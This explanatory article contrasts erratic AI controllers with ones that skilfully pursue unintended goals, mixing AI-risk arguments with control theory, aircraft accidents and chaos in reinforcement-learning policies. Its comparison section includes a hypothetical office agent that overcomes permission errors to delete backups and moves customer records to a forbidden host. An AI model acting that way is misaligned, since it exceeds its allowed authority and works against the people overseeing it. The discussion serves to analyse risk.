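# Erratic behaviour and competent pursuit of wrong goals as two dangers of AI controllers

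## What are the two dangers, and how do they differ?

A controller is a system that repeatedly observes some part of the world and chooses actions to influence it. Thermostats and airliner autopilots are controllers. Engineers now build many controllers with machine learning, and companies let AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, run parts of their software and business. Such systems can do harm in two ways. They can behave erratically, so that nobody can predict what they will bring about, or they can reliably and skilfully pursue an outcome that their designers did not want.

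Control engineers have long studied machines that oscillate or run away. Many writers on AI risk instead fear a machine that competently pursues the wrong goals. The research group AI Impacts sets out their reasoning in *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024): advanced systems will tend to have goals that people would find terrible, and the competence to achieve them. The page quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the danger is "AI that predicts correctly and steers successfully", as opposed to AI that tried to help and made a mistake. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing unintended goals or by being "a hot mess" whose actions further no goal at all. They compare the second kind of failure to industrial accidents.

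### A delivery van that fails in two ways

In a driverless delivery van, the controller is the software that reads the cameras and sets the steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers call what the controller acts on the plant, which here is the van itself, moving along its street. Controller and plant form a closed loop because each action changes what the controller observes next. When the van turns left, for example, the cameras show a different piece of road. Åström and Murray (2006), in their control engineering textbook *Feedback Systems*, describe this cycle as sensing, computation and actuation, in which the controller measures what the plant is doing, compares that with the desired behaviour, then works out a correction and applies it. They warn that simple reasoning from cause to effect breaks down here because the controller and plant influence each other, so the two have to be analysed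 as a whole. Feedback can make a system very resilient to outside disturbance, but if badly applied it can also produce oscillation or runaway behaviour.

People give a controller a specification, which is the written or mathematical statement of what it must do or avoid, and authority, which is the range of actions and resources they allow it. Suppose that the delivery firm's entire specification is "deliver every parcel within the promised hour", and that the van has authority to drive anywhere it physically can.

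One version of this van usually drives well, but now and then it swerves across the lane, one day into a hedge and another day towards oncoming traffic, so repeated trips along the same route turn out differently. The other version always arrives on time, because it drives along the pavement whenever traffic is heavy. It endangers pedestrians on every rush-hour trip, even though no part of it has malfunctioned. The firm used punctuality as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it wanted, but it also wanted the van not to hurt pedestrians.

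The pavement van makes a systematic error, meaning it errs in the same direction whenever the same situation arises. The swerving van makes random errors, which differ from run to run even when the situation is the same. Hägele and colleagues use this distinction to measure AI failures, calling the systematic part bias and the random part variance. They call the share of total error that comes from variance error-incoherence. They observe that a fresh attempt often fixes an inconsistent failure. It would not help the pavement van, which would drive on the pavement again. The pavement van's designers can forbid driving on pavements once they have seen it happen, but a longer specification does little for the swerving van, which already fails to follow the one it has.

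*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws a related but different distinction. It separates misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where the system causes harm without realizing it. Its example of a mistake is a power-grid agent that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. If an agent always overlooked maintenance records, it would burn out one line after another. This would still be a mistake in the paper's sense, and also a systematic error. Whether the system knows it is causing harm is a separate question from whether the error repeats, and only the second matters for predicting outcomes.

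Some systematic errors do not involve pursuing a goal. A van whose steering always pulls to the left will hit the same hedge every time. If someone parks a lorry in front of the hedge, that van will hit the lorry, whereas the pavement van would go round it.

### Four things people call unpredictable

The word "unpredictable" blurs the contrast between the two vans, because people use it for at least four conditions.

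One possible source of erratic behaviour is random choice. Some controllers choose among possible actions at random, as language models usually do when they produce each piece of text, so the same input can lead to different behaviour. This makes a controller erratic only if the randomness affects the outcome. A van that picks at random between two equally quick streets, for example, arrives either way.

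Another is sensitivity to small changes, which does not require chance. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives the example of billiard balls in motion. If one of them is moved a few inches, they are likely to come to rest in a very different arrangement. A van with this trait might brake or not depending on the angle of a shadow. An observer with perfect measurements could predict what it will do, but real measurements have small errors, and these can grow quickly (Lyapunov exponents measure the rate).

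Behaviour can also be unpredictable because nobody has tested the conditions in which it occurs. A van developed on dry streets may do exactly the same thing every time it snows, yet nobody could have predicted what it would do before the first snowfall. Testing removes this kind of unpredictability one condition at a time. If a test reveals a systematic error, the problem moves from one class to the other, even though the van's behaviour has not changed.

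The remaining condition is the observer's ignorance. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines visiting a distant city where a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. He does not know the streets and cannot predict each turn. He can still predict that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and every turn were different. His ignorance of the route does not make the driver erratic because, unlike randomness, sensitivity or untested behaviour, it cannot widen the range of places where the journey ends.

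### Vingean uncertainty

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how an observer facing a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident about the program's exact actions and more confident about their final result. The condition is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing about minds greater than his own.

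Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its moves, but they did know that it would play to win. The entry on *Vinge's Principle* in the same work adds that as a chess program gets stronger, we become more sure of the result and less sure of its next move.

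A thought experiment on Arbital shows how erratic and competent behaviour can differ even when they are equally hard to predict. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an onlooker who can't tell which it will choose gives each a probability of 5%. That forecast is vague but well calibrated. A second program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities the onlooker would assign to Deep Blue in the same position. The onlooker's forecasts for each move are the same for both programs, but Deep Blue will probably win the game and RandomBlue will probably lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, its opponent should expect to do worse, because the program has presumably found something good that the opponent missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, the opponent should expect to win sooner. A list of probabilities for the next action can therefore leave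 out the most important fact about a competent controller, that it chooses actions for their effects.

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that none of this is strange. If you set a room thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader argued that every working control system has this property, and proposed a test: if results stay consistent while actions vary, a control system is at work, even if nobody can see inside it. The objection seems right, and it ties Yudkowsky's point to ordinary engineering. But an observer with better information about the weather could predict the thermostat's switching, whereas a weak chess player already sees every piece on the board and lacks the skill to work out a stronger player's moves from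 them.

Vingean uncertainty also has limits. Arbital notes that it may vanish in a very simple and closed domain, where people already know the best play. Predicting the outcome with confidence also requires knowing the goal. Yudkowsky's passenger has to believe that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. If a kidnapper were driving, the car would reach its destination just as reliably, but the passenger would no longer know where that was. A competent controller can at first look erratic to someone who has mistaken its goal. Repeated observation distinguishes it from a controller that really is erratic, and a few rush hours would be enough for the pavement van. Arbital suggests that if a compact description fits the consequences of a system's past actions, one may infer that it is a goal and expect similar consequences again.

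*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that it is impossible to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives. Formal work of this kind concerns only the system's actions, so it gives no reason to expect the outcomes to vary widely. For example, Deep Blue's opponents mostly lost, even though its moves could not be predicted precisely.

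### Measuring how strongly a system steers

Optimization power is a name for how strongly a system pushes the world into a small set of outcomes that rank high by some preference order. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on it. One needs a preference order over the possible outcomes and a measure of how large the space of outcomes is, which in the simplest case is a plain count. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divide by the total, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

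optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes ranking at least as high as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a van's trip could end in 1,024 equally likely ways if nothing steered it. A controller that achieves the best ending has an optimization power of 10 bits, because that ending had a 1 in 1,024 chance and 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Achieving the second-best ending counts as 9 bits, the thirty-second-best as 5, and the worst as 0. Each additional bit halves the chance of doing at least as well without steering. Yudkowsky took the logarithm because real achievements are so improbable. It would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

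The score depends on which preference order one uses. Ranked by punctuality alone, the pavement van's trip may well be the best of the 1,024, worth 10 bits. If every trip that endangers nobody ranks above every trip that endangers someone, and 768 of the endings are harmless, the same trip comes 769th at best and its score falls to about 0.4 bits. Any outcome also comes top of some order. For any sequence of 30 coin tosses, one can invent a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky replies that attributing a goal to a system is justified only if it shortens the overall description of what one observes, including future events. A coin that always lands heads is fully described by saying so, and attributing a goal to it would not shorten that description.

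The baseline causes as much difficulty, because the formula depends on what would have happened without any optimization, and for a van in a town there is no obvious answer. If someone widens the list of possible endings from 1,024 to 4,096 by counting those in neighbouring towns, the best delivery gains 2 bits though the van has driven no better. Several comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* raise this problem. One compares two tasks that each require 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ; in the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. Only two strings satisfy the first condition, all zeros and all ones, which gives 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings would make a pleasant song, so the song scores lower, although it is much harder to produce than the first string, which takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky answered that the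 first task looks easy only to someone who can already see the short program. For a random search, it would be the harder of the two.

Another comment, more relevant to danger, describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next toss. Its target covers half the possibilities, so it can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then encloses a star in energy collectors to power an endless check that the coin is really gone. The score measures how narrow a target the system hit, not what else it did to the world. It also doesn't separate ability from resources. As the same commenter put it, a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account has vastly more optimization power than Einstein. In control terms, the password increases his authority but not his intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate exact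 values for the vast majority of real problems. The bits are best used to think about comparisons, with the preference order stated each time.

Flint bases his definition on disturbance instead of improbability. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. His smallest example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at the same number. A team building a house also qualifies, since the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. The billiard balls don't qualify, and neither does a satellite. Although its motion is regular, it stays in its new orbit after a push.

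This approach suits closed loops, since Flint treats the controller and what it controls as one physical system. Instead of guessing at a baseline, an engineer can push the system and see where it ends up. The definition also has drawbacks. It includes a growing tree, which regrows after someone cuts off a branch but has no goal in the ordinary sense. It classes states only as target or non-target, where a preference order would allow degrees. Whether a system qualifies also depends on the kind of push. Flint remarks that a self-driving car may cope with being moved to another position on the road but fail if someone alters critical memory in its computer.

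Some alterations of that sort would leave a machine working but change its goal. Flint describes a robot that makes sure a ball reaches the bottom of a valley. If the sign of a few critical calculations were reversed, the robot would work to place the ball at the highest point instead, and it could still overcome obstacles. He calls this property retargetability. An equally small corruption of memory might leave the robot inert, so the size of a fault is a poor guide to which danger will follow.

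### Strength and predictability combined

Strong steering and predictable outcomes often go together, but either can occur without the other.

| | Outcomes easy to foretell | Outcomes hard to foretell |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak optimization** | A thermostat keeps a room near 20°C | The swerving van ends up in a hedge, in the wrong lane or at the customer's door |
| **Strong optimization** | The pavement van reaches the right door on time through any traffic | An office agent interprets the same instruction differently on each run and carries out each interpretation skilfully |

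The thermostat counts as weak because its target is fairly large. If an unheated room could settle anywhere in a 32-degree range, keeping it within a one-degree band takes 5 bits. Finding one door in a town at a particular hour takes many more, given a realistic count of possible outcomes. A van that found the door just as reliably but stayed on the road would be in the same cell as the van that drives on the pavement, because neither strength nor predictability determines whether the target is good.

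The office agent optimizes strongly, meaning that it hits a small target on each run, but its behaviour is erratic because the target changes between runs. Suppose a firm tells the agent to reduce the cost of storing data. On one run it deletes the old backups, getting past every permission error. On another it moves customer records to a cheaper host in a country where the firm isn't allowed to keep them. An analyst who compared the runs would find wide variation and might blame the harm on random error. But an employee who tried to save the backups during the first run would find the agent getting round each obstacle.

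## Why do well-designed feedback controllers become unstable?

A controller with the right goal and no broken parts can still swing further from its target with every correction. Suppose the delivery van drifts towards the left kerb and its software steers right. If the cameras, computer and steering motor together take half a second to respond, the wheels are still turned to the right when the van is back in the middle of the lane, so it overshoots. The software then steers left, and that correction comes late too. The swings die out if the corrections are gentle, but grow if they are too strong.

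Engineers call a controller unstable when its swings grow instead of dying out. A few hundredths of a second of delay, or a few per cent of steering force, can determine which happens, so small changes that nobody has measured can make the controller erratic.

### Loop gain, sensitivity and margins

Engineers analyse a loop one frequency at a time. Imagine a small sideways wobble of the van, at one cycle per second, and follow it once round the loop through the cameras, software, steering and tyres. It comes back at the same frequency but with a different size and some delay. The loop gain, L, is a complex number that records both changes, and it differs from one frequency to the next. The sensitivity function S gives the fraction of a disturbance that remains once the loop has responded:

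S = 1 / (1 + L)

If L is 9 at some frequency, S is 0.1, so feedback cuts disturbances at that frequency to a tenth of their size. If L is close to zero, S is about 1 and feedback does almost nothing. If L is near −1, the correction arrives half a cycle late and adds to the oscillation it should oppose, so S becomes very large. At exactly −1, the oscillation continues even with no disturbance.

Stability margins measure how far a feedback loop is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra delay the loop can tolerate, expressed in degrees of a cycle. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* reports that flight-control engineers typically require a gain margin of 6 decibels, which lets the strength roughly double or halve, and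 a phase margin of 45°, or an eighth of a cycle.

Each margin holds only if nothing else changes. A loop can pass both tests and still become unstable when its strength and delay shift slightly together. The peak sensitivity Ms, which is the largest value of S at any frequency, is a better single measure. The shortest distance from L to −1 is 1/Ms, and the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(1/(2Ms)).

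### What the Bode integral conserves

A designer would like S to be small at every frequency. Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers in the 1940s, found a law that rules this out. It holds for any stable closed loop that is linear, has one input and one output, and has a gain that falls off fast enough at high frequencies:

∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

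Here ω is frequency in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s). An unstable pole describes how fast errors grow when nothing controls the system. With a pole of 6 rad/s, a small error grows about 400-fold in a second.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If neither the plant nor the controller has an unstable pole, the total over all frequencies is zero. Cutting disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to 1 rad/s contributes −ln 10, or about −2.3, so the remaining frequencies must contribute +2.3. This means amplifying disturbances by about 26% if the amplification is spread evenly over the next 10 rad/s, or tenfold if it is confined to the next 1 rad/s. An unstable plant adds a fixed positive amount to the total, whatever the controller, so even more amplification is required.

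Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell who first presented this argument in a 1989 lecture, calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who moves dirt around but never gets rid of any. Stein argues that the designer can't spread it thinly enough over the endless range of high frequencies to make it harmless, because the loop would have to behave precisely as designed over a very wide range. Real hardware doesn't, because structures bend, computers sample at intervals and motors lag. He calls the frequency up to which the loop still follows its design the available bandwidth, and nearly all the amplification has to fit below it.

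A long stick is easier to balance on your hand than a short one because shorter sticks fall faster and human reflexes are good only up to about two cycles per second. The stick's unstable pole, which determines how fast it falls, is √(g/length), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Stein estimates that sensitivity rises dramatically for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half.

### The X-29 calculation

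The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable on purpose, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which wastes lift and adds weight. They wanted it to be mildly unstable at supersonic speeds, but this made it severely unstable at subsonic speeds, with a pole as large as 6 rad/s. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Several teams tried to design a controller that met the military's stability margins, and they argued for years about what the others were doing wrong.

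Stein showed afterwards that a short calculation could have settled the matter. He assumed a favourable shape for S. It rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 rad/s, the range in which the aircraft should follow commands well, then stays flat at its peak up to an available bandwidth of 40 rad/s, and equals 1 beyond that. Putting this shape into the Bode integral gives

3 × (ln Ms − 1) + (40 − 3) × ln Ms = π × 6

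Ms = exp((π × 6 + 3) / 40) ≈ 1.73

A peak of 1.73 guarantees a phase margin of only about 34°, compared with the usual 45°. (Stein gives the peak as about 1.75, and found that a realizable version of this shape had a margin of at most 35°.) Giving up good tracking altogether, by replacing the 3 with 0, raises the guarantee only to about 36°. With the same hardware, a stable aircraft would have had about 55°. Guaranteeing 45° with the pole at 6 would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s.

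No team found a controller that met the requirement, and the X-29 flew only because officials relaxed it. The aircraft then completed 374 test flights without incident. A thin margin doesn't by itself make a crash likely, but it leaves less room for the designers' mistakes.

Grauer, an engineer at NASA, rechecked the calculation against detailed models of the aircraft. He accepts 40 rad/s as an appropriate figure but disputes Stein's reasons for it. Stein attributed the limit to fuselage bending and the computer's sampling rate. However, the first bending modes were at about 70 rad/s, according to NASA documents, and Grauer judges that the computer was fast enough. He attributes the limit mainly to the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 rad/s, and their interaction with the control law. In one of his models, the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s with the basic controller, and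 adding the sensor and filters lowered it to 16. It rose to 40 when he included the X-29's lead compensation, which offsets delay by responding to how fast a signal is changing. The Bode integral had the same value in all three cases.

Bode's law therefore still holds, but the available bandwidth depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware. This makes the bandwidth hard to know in advance. An engineer who had used the actuator's 20 rad/s would have predicted a peak sensitivity of about 3, which is too pessimistic. Yet the X-29 was also less robust than Stein's curves suggest. At Mach 0.9, Grauer's model of its normal controller has a peak sensitivity of 2.7 and a phase margin of 35°, which allows only about 43 milliseconds of extra delay. Grauer concludes that the method offers useful insight but is too imprecise to use for design.

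### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margins

Even a mathematically optimal controller can become unstable. A standard design method minimizes a quadratic cost, the sum of squared errors and squared control effort over time. If the resulting controller can measure every state variable of the plant exactly, it is guaranteed a phase margin of at least 60° and stays stable even if the loop gain is halved. In practice, measurements are noisy and incomplete, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which makes the best estimate of the plant's state from the available data. The combination is still optimal for the cost, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

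Doyle proved it with one small example, a plant with two state variables. Suppose the actuator is really m times as strong as the controller's model assumes. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m) × d × f > 0

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The number q is the weight that the designer puts on errors, and σ is the assumed strength of the noise that disturbs the plant. If both are 60, d and f are both 10, and m has to stay below 1.01. An actuator just 1% stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. A second condition limits how weak the actuator can be, and as q and σ grow, the tolerance shrinks towards zero in both directions.

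The optimization worked correctly here. It found the controller that minimized the objective for exactly the plant and noise in the model, but that objective included no penalty for errors in the model. Engineers had often raised q and σ because they believed this made a loop less sensitive.

Not every such controller is fragile. In Doyle's example, the noise acts on both state variables. If the noise enters only where the actuator does, a designer can recover good margins by tuning the filter as if the noise were very strong. But engineers have to check the margins of each design, even when the plant is stable.

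### When actuators reach their limits

The calculations so far assume that a doubled error can always produce a doubled correction, but real actuators have a maximum travel and a maximum speed. Stein points out that with these limits, no controller can stabilize an unstable plant from every starting point. If a disturbance is large enough, even the full correction is too weak, and the error keeps growing. In his simulation of the X-29 aircraft, small commands produced an orderly response. Once the control surfaces were moving at full speed, a very slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge.

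A prototype of the Saab Gripen, another unstable fighter, crashed on landing in 1989 for this reason. Its control surfaces reached their limits and the aircraft began to oscillate. Saab redesigned the control laws, but the new version had an accident with similar causes in 1993. Saab then redesigned them again, this time successfully.

Stein interprets the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the same way, counting the operators and their rules as part of the controller. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. This instability was no faster than that of a ten-foot stick balanced on end. The operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods and switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When steam began to build up, the power controller inserted its three available banks of rods at maximum speed, but Stein argues that this was too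 little and too slow.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect at low altitude and almost none at the top of its flight, so no single controller gain suited the whole flight. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, therefore carried a controller that adjusted its own gain, the Honeywell MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the gain rose until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and a gain changer then kept the oscillation below a set size. The system was meant to run with almost no gain margin, because the highest usable gain gave the best response. It flew 65 times, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft on flights out of the atmosphere.

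The gain changer used small vibrations within a band of frequencies to measure stability, and other signals could cause errors. Electrical noise resembled the vibrations and lowered the gain when the aircraft needed it to be high. Large or rapid commands saturated the electronics and masked the vibrations, so the gain rose past the critical value. The tail surfaces then could not keep up, and the oscillation sustained itself. Since the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, a demand for pitch could use up all the control available for roll, as happened briefly on two flights.

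On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up to about 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct what followed:

- One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc. This disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments.
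- Adams switched his main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots rarely used. He then rocked the wings for an experiment, further than planned, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right.
- He reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, which suppress unwanted rotation. Ground control told him that he was looking "real good".
- Just after the top of the climb he took direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air. He very likely forgot to disengage the MH-96, as procedure required, and he seems to have read the display as if it were in its normal mode.
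- Nearly four minutes after launch he reported a spin. About half a minute later the aircraft came out of it, upside down in a 45° dive.
- Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a constant size. It drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26° per second. Within 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died.

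Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, specialists in adaptive control, simulated the aircraft in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They used a reconstruction of the MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. One explanation, given in Dydek's *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007), is that undamped oscillations kept the gain changer from setting the gain correctly. The team then simulated the same aircraft and fault with a modern adaptive controller, designed with a mathematical proof of stability, and the aircraft completed the flight. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) returns to the accident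 with a design of this kind that allows for the limited travel of the actuators.

NASA's later review puts more weight on the electrical disturbance and its effects on the pilot. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, examined how the people and the automatic systems interacted. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, emphasize failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, which affected the aircraft's motion and Adams's decisions. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and, while it lasted, left Adams without reliable control. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

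NASA's account of the early part of the flight is better supported because it rests on telemetry and a timed record of events. The 80% loss in the simulation is an assumption, so the result shows that such a fault would have been enough to cause a crash like this one, but not that the fault occurred. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never recovered from its spin. Dydek and colleagues go too far when they claim that a modern controller would have flown all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights safely. They tested one assumed fault, whereas Adams also had misleading instruments and a confusing display. Both accounts include the limit cycle. Barshi and colleagues say it destroyed the aircraft after Adams had come out of the spin, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it.

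### Highly optimized tolerance

Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson later proposed that this kind of fragility is common in systems that design or evolution has tuned for high performance. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they argue that such systems withstand the disturbances they were designed for but become hypersensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

The model is a forest on a square grid, 32 squares to a side in the numerical examples. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after the spark. In a large forest planted at random, the yield is highest when about 59% of squares hold trees. Beyond that density, most trees join into one huge cluster that a single spark can destroy.

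A designer who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. In one version, sparks were concentrated towards one corner, and Carlson and Doyle added trees to an empty grid one at a time, placing each where it raised the expected yield most. The yield rose above 90%. The empty squares formed firebreaks, which enclosed small clusters of trees where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare. Fire sizes followed a power law, with most fires small and a few very large.

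Suppose firebreaks divide a simpler forest of 100 trees into ten blocks, and 99% of sparks hit the 18 trees nearest a road. If the planner tunes the layout to this pattern, dividing those 18 trees into nine blocks of two and leaving the other 82 as one block, the average fire destroys 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 82, or about 2.8 trees. Ten equal blocks would lose 10 trees per fire. But if sparks start to land evenly across the forest, the tuned layout loses about 68 trees per fire, while the equal blocks still lose 10.

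The tuned forest is just as sensitive to mistakes in its construction. One tree in a gap that should be empty lets fire spread to the next cluster, whereas a few misplaced trees in a random forest don't change the overall pattern of fires. Carlson and Doyle see the same combination in computer networks, which keep working well when a router fails but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

Carlson and Doyle caution that the model does not realistically represent any specific system, and that in real systems it can be hard to separate the effects of design from those of ordinary physics. They suggest that if small rearrangements radically change how a system behaves, it is probably highly optimized. That test is weak on its own, because colliding billiard balls are also hypersensitive even though they have not been optimized.

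The fragility also depends on what the designer optimizes. The planner above minimized average losses for one pattern of sparks. A planner who cared about the worst case would have chosen equal blocks and accepted more damage in ordinary years. Carlson and Doyle accept that designers can protect against further uncertainties by giving up some yield, and note that engineers commonly do so. So optimization produces this kind of fragility when the objective leaves out a disturbance that later occurs, as Doyle's quadratic cost left out errors in the model.

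The forest model also has no feedback, because its firebreaks stay fixed during a fire. It is therefore only an analogy for controllers, while the Bode integral and Doyle's 1978 result are theorems about feedback loops. Those theorems concern linear controllers, and a neural network can add chaotic behaviour of its own.

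## How predictable are controllers trained by machine learning?

An engineer who designs an autopilot by hand chooses its equations. In reinforcement learning, the engineer instead chooses a reward, a number that scores each moment of the task, and a training program finds the controller, which researchers call a policy. The program starts with a neural network with random settings, lets it act (usually in a simulation), and adjusts the settings so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. After millions of steps the network may walk or balance well, but nobody has worked out in advance how it will respond to each situation.

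Training aims to maximize a discounted sum of rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the most common choice, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, so a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its value.

### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

Suppose two copies of a robot start in almost the same position and run the same policy, with no randomness anywhere. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which they drift apart. If they start a small distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

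d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

The exact definition of λ takes the limit as the starting difference approaches zero and the length of the run approaches infinity. If λ is negative, the difference shrinks and the two robots end up moving alike. If λ is 0.05 per step, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in ln(10,000)/0.05, or about 184 steps. Each tenfold improvement in how precisely sensors measure the starting position delays the divergence by only about 46 steps.

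The distance can't grow for ever, because a robot's joints and speed have limits. In a chaotic system, nearby paths separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region. (Formally, there is one exponent for each dimension of the system's state. In a chaotic system the largest is positive but the sum of them all is negative.)

### Chaos in simulated robots

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for trained policies. They used three leading training methods (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks, ranging from moving a point mass to making a cheetah-like robot run, with three random seeds for each combination of method and task. For each policy, they shifted 20 starting states by 0.0001 and tracked the resulting differences for 1,000 steps.

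All three methods produced chaotic motion in the four hardest tasks, in which a robot has to stand, walk or run. In the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents and Dreamer V3 had small positive ones. A controller that did nothing had an exponent of zero in every task, so the trained policies were responsible for the chaos. In one test, Young and Pugeault changed the angle of a walking robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees. The runs separated after about 50 steps and their total rewards differed markedly, although the policy performed well on average.

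As a remedy, Young and Pugeault changed how Dreamer V3 trains. This method learns a model of the robot's surroundings and uses it to predict the results of each action. The model is partly random, so repeated predictions from the same point differ. Young and Pugeault generated three predicted futures at a time and penalized the policy for the variance between them. The exponent, which measures how fast small differences grow, fell in six of the seven tasks, while rewards stayed broadly similar. For the standing robot it fell from 0.169 to 0.065, so a difference of 0.0001 takes about 141 steps to reach 1 instead of 55. For the walking robot it fell only from 0.161 to 0.141, and it became negative only for the point mass. When the researchers added noise to every observation in six of the tasks, the new policies did significantly better than ordinary Dreamer V3 in four of them and about as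 well in the other two.

The do-nothing controller doesn't show whether good walking has to be chaotic, because a robot that does nothing falls over. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) give better evidence that it doesn't have to be. They trace the chaos to rewards that leave much of the robot's state unconstrained. For example, the reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the policy isn't rewarded for correcting small differences in how the limbs move. Their method records 128 runs of a trained policy and picks the one with the highest total reward. It then drops the original reward and retrains the policy to stay close to that run.

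With SAC, this cut the humanoid's exponent from 0.19 to 0.003. The humanoid's score rose slightly, from 920 to 940 out of a possible 1,000, because the chaotic motion had often made it fall over. A simpler two-legged walker kept its score of about 975 while its exponent fell from 0.066 to 0.005. The paper also reports a roughly tenfold reduction for another training method, PPO, but its own figures show that PPO's exponent fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.2 in five tasks and rose in the sixth.

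This kind of retraining makes a robot repeat its highest-scoring behaviour. If the reward is a poor proxy for what the designers want, the robot will repeat the wrong behaviour more consistently.

### When reward becomes a fractal

Chaos also makes policies harder to train. Many training methods estimate which small change to the network's settings would raise the total reward fastest, make that change and repeat. For this to work, the total reward has to vary smoothly with the settings. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, showed that it can instead be a fractal, jagged at every scale, if

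λ > −ln γ

With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01, and most of the chaotic policies above exceed it.

The condition comes from a race between two exponentials. A change of size ε in the settings alters the robot's path slightly, and the difference grows in proportion to e^(λt). Meanwhile the weight of later rewards shrinks in proportion to γ^t. If the difference grows faster than the weight shrinks, the total keeps changing until the two paths have nothing in common, after about ln(1/ε)/λ steps. The weight that remains at that point is ε^α, where

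α = −ln γ / λ

A change of size ε in the settings can alter the total reward by an amount proportional to ε^α. At λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, α is about 0.2, so making the change 100,000 times smaller makes its possible effect on the reward only ten times smaller. The training program may therefore find no slope to follow, even at very small scales.

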